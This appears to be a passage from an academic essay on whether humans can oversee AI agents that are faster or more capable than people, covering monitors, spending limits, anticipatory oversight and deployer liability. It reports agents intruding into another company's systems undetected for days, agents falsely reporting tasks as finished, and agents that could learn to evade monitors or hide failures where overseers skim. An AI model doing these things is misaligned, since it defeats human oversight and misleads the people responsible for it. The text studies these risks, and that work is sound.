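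The objection holds for analyses that nobody checks, so each "yes" has to refer to something an outsider could test. For time, that is the log of expired calls, and for knowledge, the result of the planted dangers. For authority, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats a review as advisory if the action can still run after a rejection is recorded, and as effective if the rejection triggers something that stops execution. An inspector can test this in an afternoon by rejecting an action and seeing whether it still runs.

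The deployer must also include itself on its list. In the robot example, the entry for "too many calls expire" should name whoever sets the number of robots and the length of the veto period. Operators should be able to dispute the entries about themselves, since they know which checks they skip when they are busy.

An analysis can also create evidence against the deployer that commissions it. A deployer that has calculated that 58% of calls expire knows about the danger, so if it changes nothing, it meets the epistemic condition for responsibility for the next accident. Some deployers will therefore prefer not to do the calculation. This is a good reason for regulators to require it and for courts to treat its absence as the deployer's failing, since the operator can't find out the expiry rate herself.

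## Can any human control AI agents that are faster or more capable than people?

AI agents that work on computers could make it common for nobody to pass the checks for authority, time, attention and knowledge. An agent can take many steps while a person is still reading about the first, and it may do things she cannot judge.

### Stating the question

Human control of faster or more capable AI agents depends on whether, for a given harm, any person has a feasible strategy that prevents it and knows enough to use that strategy. A feasible strategy is uniform, simple enough for that person to follow, and quick enough to work in time.

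A person can nearly always prevent an AI agent from causing harm by never switching it on, like the drone operator who always presses stop. The harder question is whether they can prevent the harm while the agent still does useful work. The answer can depend on the harm, since the same person may be able to stop an agent from overspending but not from giving bad legal advice.

### Speed, number and comprehension

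Human control faces three obstacles. The first is speed, because an action can be over before anyone can respond. The second is number, because there can be more actions than the available people can check. The third is comprehension, because a person may have time to examine an action and still be unable to tell whether it is harmful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes a similar distinction. It calls the joint effect of speed and number "oversight saturation" and treats "oversight illegibility" as a separate failure.

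Suppose an agent acts every five seconds and a reviewer needs a minute to check each action. One agent then creates 12 minutes of checking every minute. If the deployer slows the agent to one action every two minutes, the reviewer can check everything and is busy half the time. Checking 50 agents at that slower rate would take 25 reviewers working full time. A single reviewer could check everything the 50 agents did only if each acted at most once every 50 minutes.

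| Obstacle | Does slowing the agents help? | Do more reviewers help? |
|---|---|---|
| speed | yes | no, if none of them can react in time |
| number | yes, if the agents slow down enough | yes |
| comprehension | no | only if the new reviewers know more |

Now suppose the agent proposes a change to a bank's payment software. Either the change is safe or it contains a flaw that the reviewer wouldn't recognise even if she saw it. Giving her a week instead of a minute doesn't help, because she can't tell the two cases apart.

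Groups of agents are harder to understand because they divide the planning, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Reid and colleagues add that the reasoning an agent writes down may not match the strategy it acts on, although they still consider it one of the best sources available. They suggest testing reviewers by asking them to reconstruct what happened in a completed piece of work, and measuring their accuracy and the time they take. The test could also show whether reviewers lack time or don't understand the work, since more time would improve their accuracy only if time was the problem.

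A person can understand the work of an agent more capable than they are, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to factor 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer. In a related point about where agents work well, Reid and colleagues note that programs can verify much of what a coding agent produces, whereas legal work needs a qualified lawyer's assessment and a long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with.

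### Eleven to twenty July 2026

An incident in 2026 shows that people can lose control of AI agents even when they have days to act. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the two companies first communicated about the intrusion on or around 20 July, a week after it ended. By then OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, in Hindustan Times, reports that staff found the evidence in internal logs on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had published a post on the 16th. OpenAI said that Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't list them.

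Two days is plenty of time to stop an agent that somebody has noticed. The dates therefore suggest that the number of tests was more of a problem than the agent's speed. People familiar with OpenAI's work told Reuters that it often runs many tests at once, which produce more data than staff can easily monitor. Someone who first learned of the intrusion on 18 July could no longer prevent it. Whether someone should have looked at the logs a week earlier depends on whose job it was and how much else they had to read.

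### The pessimistic case

A deployer could slow its agents and hire more reviewers, but the reviewers might get worse at the job by doing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is less prepared for the rare cases where she has to take over.

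They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts her approval as a success, training favours plans that are easy to skim. If an agent can predict what she won't inspect, its failures may end up in the parts she skips. She would then lose the ability to tell good plans from bad ones, partly because the agent had adapted to her.

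Nobody has shown that this loop operates in deployed agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from users' own accounts and from research on other uses of AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They don't claim that oversight of agents is impossible, and they recommend ways to improve it. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly people can learn the harder task of authorising actions.

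Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the usual emergency measures will work. A kill switch that shuts an agent down after certain events requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is difficult if the agent keeps meeting new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has published a secret or made a payment. The first objection applies mainly to automatic switches. A person can press stop without having listed the reasons beforehand, but she has to notice that something is wrong.

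Article 14 of the EU's AI Act assumes that an overseer can follow what the system is doing and can halt it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues consider both assumptions hard to satisfy for agents. They also find that the Act requires providers to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but doesn't clearly require the deployer to carry out the specified ones.

### Limits set in advance

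A person can control some agents without understanding them. Suppose a manager gives a purchasing agent a payment card with a $200 limit and no other way to spend money. She can guarantee that it won't spend more than $200, no matter how fast it acts or how strange its reasons are. She also meets the tracing condition for overspending, because she understands what the limit does and knows that she will have to answer for it.

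The guarantee weakens as the number of agents grows. A hundred agents with the same card can together spend $20,000. An agent without permission to do something may also ask an agent that has permission to do it. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and checking authority again before every privileged action. They also warn that if a supervising agent is shut down, the agents it launched may keep running unless the stop signal reaches them too.

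Some harms don't involve anything a manager can cap. If the purchasing agent may also write to suppliers, it can mislead them without spending any money. The manager could take away its email, but each restriction makes the agent less useful. According to Reid and colleagues, organisations usually get an agent approved by narrowing what it may do until an ordinary risk assessment can cover it, which favours procedural tasks. For a general-purpose agent, the risk assessor would have to sign off on activities that nobody can list. If she signs anyway because her employer needs a signature, the form identifies someone to blame but doesn't satisfy the tracing condition.

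When agents from several organisations interact, there may be no single person who can set sufficient limits on them. Each manager can restrict her own agent, but preventing a harm that arises from the interaction may require all the managers to act together. The tracing condition requires one person who understands the system, and in this case perhaps only a group does.

### Monitors that a person answers for

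A second AI system can check every action as fast as the agents act and pass suspicious ones to a person. Jarmak recommends automated layers of review in which people "calibrate the layers and own the final verdict". Whether that verdict gives people meaningful control depends on how many actions are flagged and how many they can review.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones for a human reviewer. She gets about 1,009 flags a day, nine of them correct, and would need nearly 17 hours to check them at a minute each. If the monitor flags only 0.1% of the harmless actions, she gets about 109 flags and finishes in under two hours. Either way, the monitor misses one harmful action a day.

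The monitor's owner can still satisfy the tracing condition for harm the monitor misses if she has measured how often it misses, can change its settings and can stop the agents when the miss rate rises. She then understands the monitor much as an engineer understands a smoke detector, without following each decision. If she has only inherited the title of "owner", she meets none of these conditions.

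Human understanding limits what an overseer can measure, because she finds the miss rate by planting known faults and can plant only those that somebody was able to think of. A monitor built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues add that training an agent against a monitor's scores creates pressure to evade the monitor, and they recommend keeping those scores out of training altogether.

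*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. A separate mechanism decides when an action needs approval, so the agent cannot suppress the request. Once a person approves an action, the mechanism carries out only that action. If too many requests arrive, it restricts what the agent may do or requires a second approver. These features give people real power. But the design also records every approval against a named person, which makes "reflexive approval" attributable to them, and it does not address the quality of their judgement. The record is evidence of responsibility only if the deployer can also show that the person had the time and understanding to refuse.

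### Anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should state in advance the reasons an agent should act on, in addition to restrictions such as a spending limit. Its example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She would lose the benefit of having the agent if she approved each message, but she would miss what matters to her if she looked only at overall patterns.

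They propose that she write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content:

- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first;
- what it may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her.

The agent then works by itself. Afterwards she compares what it did with the agenda, revises the agenda and lets the agent run again. Anticipatory oversight still lets her intervene during the work, because the agenda specifies when the agent must call her.

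Their central claim uses the scale of proximal and distal reasons. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible proximal reason, such as a full calendar. Most of the declined requests turn out to come from students, who tend to write at short notice. No single refusal looks wrong, but the agent has failed to track a distal reason, the leader's commitment to mentoring. Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to individual actions cannot supply such reasons, and that they must be in place before the agent acts.

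This explains well why approving actions one at a time can miss a harm. The example also shows a limit, because the leader learns only after a week of refusals that she should have mentioned students. That delay is tolerable for meetings, which she can rearrange. An irreversible harm would already have happened by then, so she would have to anticipate it or find it by testing the agenda in a simulation, which they also suggest.

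Tracking, at least, can then be tested. If she raises the priority of students in the agenda, the agent should refuse students less often. If it doesn't, she has written down her values but does not control the agent.

Baum and colleagues also answer Veluwenkamp's objection that a reason that applies to everyone can't show whose reasons a system tracks. They reply that the reasons in the agenda apply to the leader through her roles, such as supervising these students, so they are hers. This answer works for mentoring, but less well for a reason anyone would have, such as not endangering strangers. Baum and colleagues accept that their account covers only cases with a person in such a role.

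After a harm, she has *strict moral answerability*, meaning she must explain and justify how she set up and supervised the agent, even if she did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the particular event. Baum and colleagues base this duty on her earlier opportunity to take precautions. She can still escape blame by showing that the agenda was adequate or that she had an excuse. If the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the provider must answer as well, and neither party's share reduces the other's.

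This meets the tracing condition if the leader understands the agent well enough for her precautions to work. If she doesn't, holding her strictly answerable still means that someone must explain a harm, but this is uncomfortably close to merely naming someone, and a harm can still occur for which nobody deserves blame. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre". They therefore require that the agenda express reasons and not merely rules, that the leader can compare the agent's record with it, and that her revisions reach the agent promptly.

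These requirements address the speed and number of agents' actions better than a person's ability to understand them. The overseer no longer has to check every action, but she must be able to understand the record, and the record must be accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which some deployed agents reported finishing a task that the system's state showed was unfinished. They do not cover agents that negotiate with one another or cases where several people share oversight.

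### What would refute each side?

The pessimists would be wrong if people supervising agents at a realistic pace kept catching planted harms for months without getting worse at it, including harms in work they couldn't have done themselves. They would also be wrong, in a narrower way, if strictly limited agents proved useful for most of what people want from them, because nobody would then need to follow each action.

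The argument that people can control such agents would fail if reviewers with unlimited time and good tools still couldn't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. It would also fail if agents often did serious harm while respecting every limit, or if monitors regularly missed the agents' faults. A single disaster would be weaker evidence against it, because the deployer might have ignored the available methods.

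Neither side has this evidence yet. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or only proposes concepts and frameworks. The existing evidence seems to show that a person can't control a fast agent by approving its every action, but it doesn't show that controls set in advance will hold for agents whose work nobody can evaluate.

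### Is deploying it the responsible act?

Even if nobody can control an agent while it is running, somebody chose to run it. Reed and colleagues explain that data protection law already treats an organisation that lets an AI system decide how to process personal data as having made that decision itself, because it chose the system. The Dutch tax authority used software that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected the argument.

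Reed and colleagues warn against reading this too strictly. Legal responsibility for a machine usually depends on what its user could foresee and which precautions they took, and regulators' guidance often treats even apparently absolute duties as something like due diligence. A deployer might therefore plead that it couldn't have predicted what the agent did. That excuse is reasonable if the deployer had good grounds to think someone could stop the agent in time, but weak if it knew, or would have known from a simple check, that nobody could. A deployer can know it is taking an uncontrolled risk with other people's safety without foreseeing the particular harm.

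Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the duty to guard against harm, holding that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until people can oversee it properly. A person who decides to deploy it anyway meets the tracing condition if she understands that the agent is beyond control and that others may blame her for its effects. She is then responsible for exposing people to the risk, and for any resulting harm of the kind that made the risk unacceptable. An executive is less to blame if staff or a supplier hid the problem, and those who hid it are more to blame.

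The decision has to cover testing as well as release. The July intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing its models, including one it hadn't released, so a review held only before release would have come too late.
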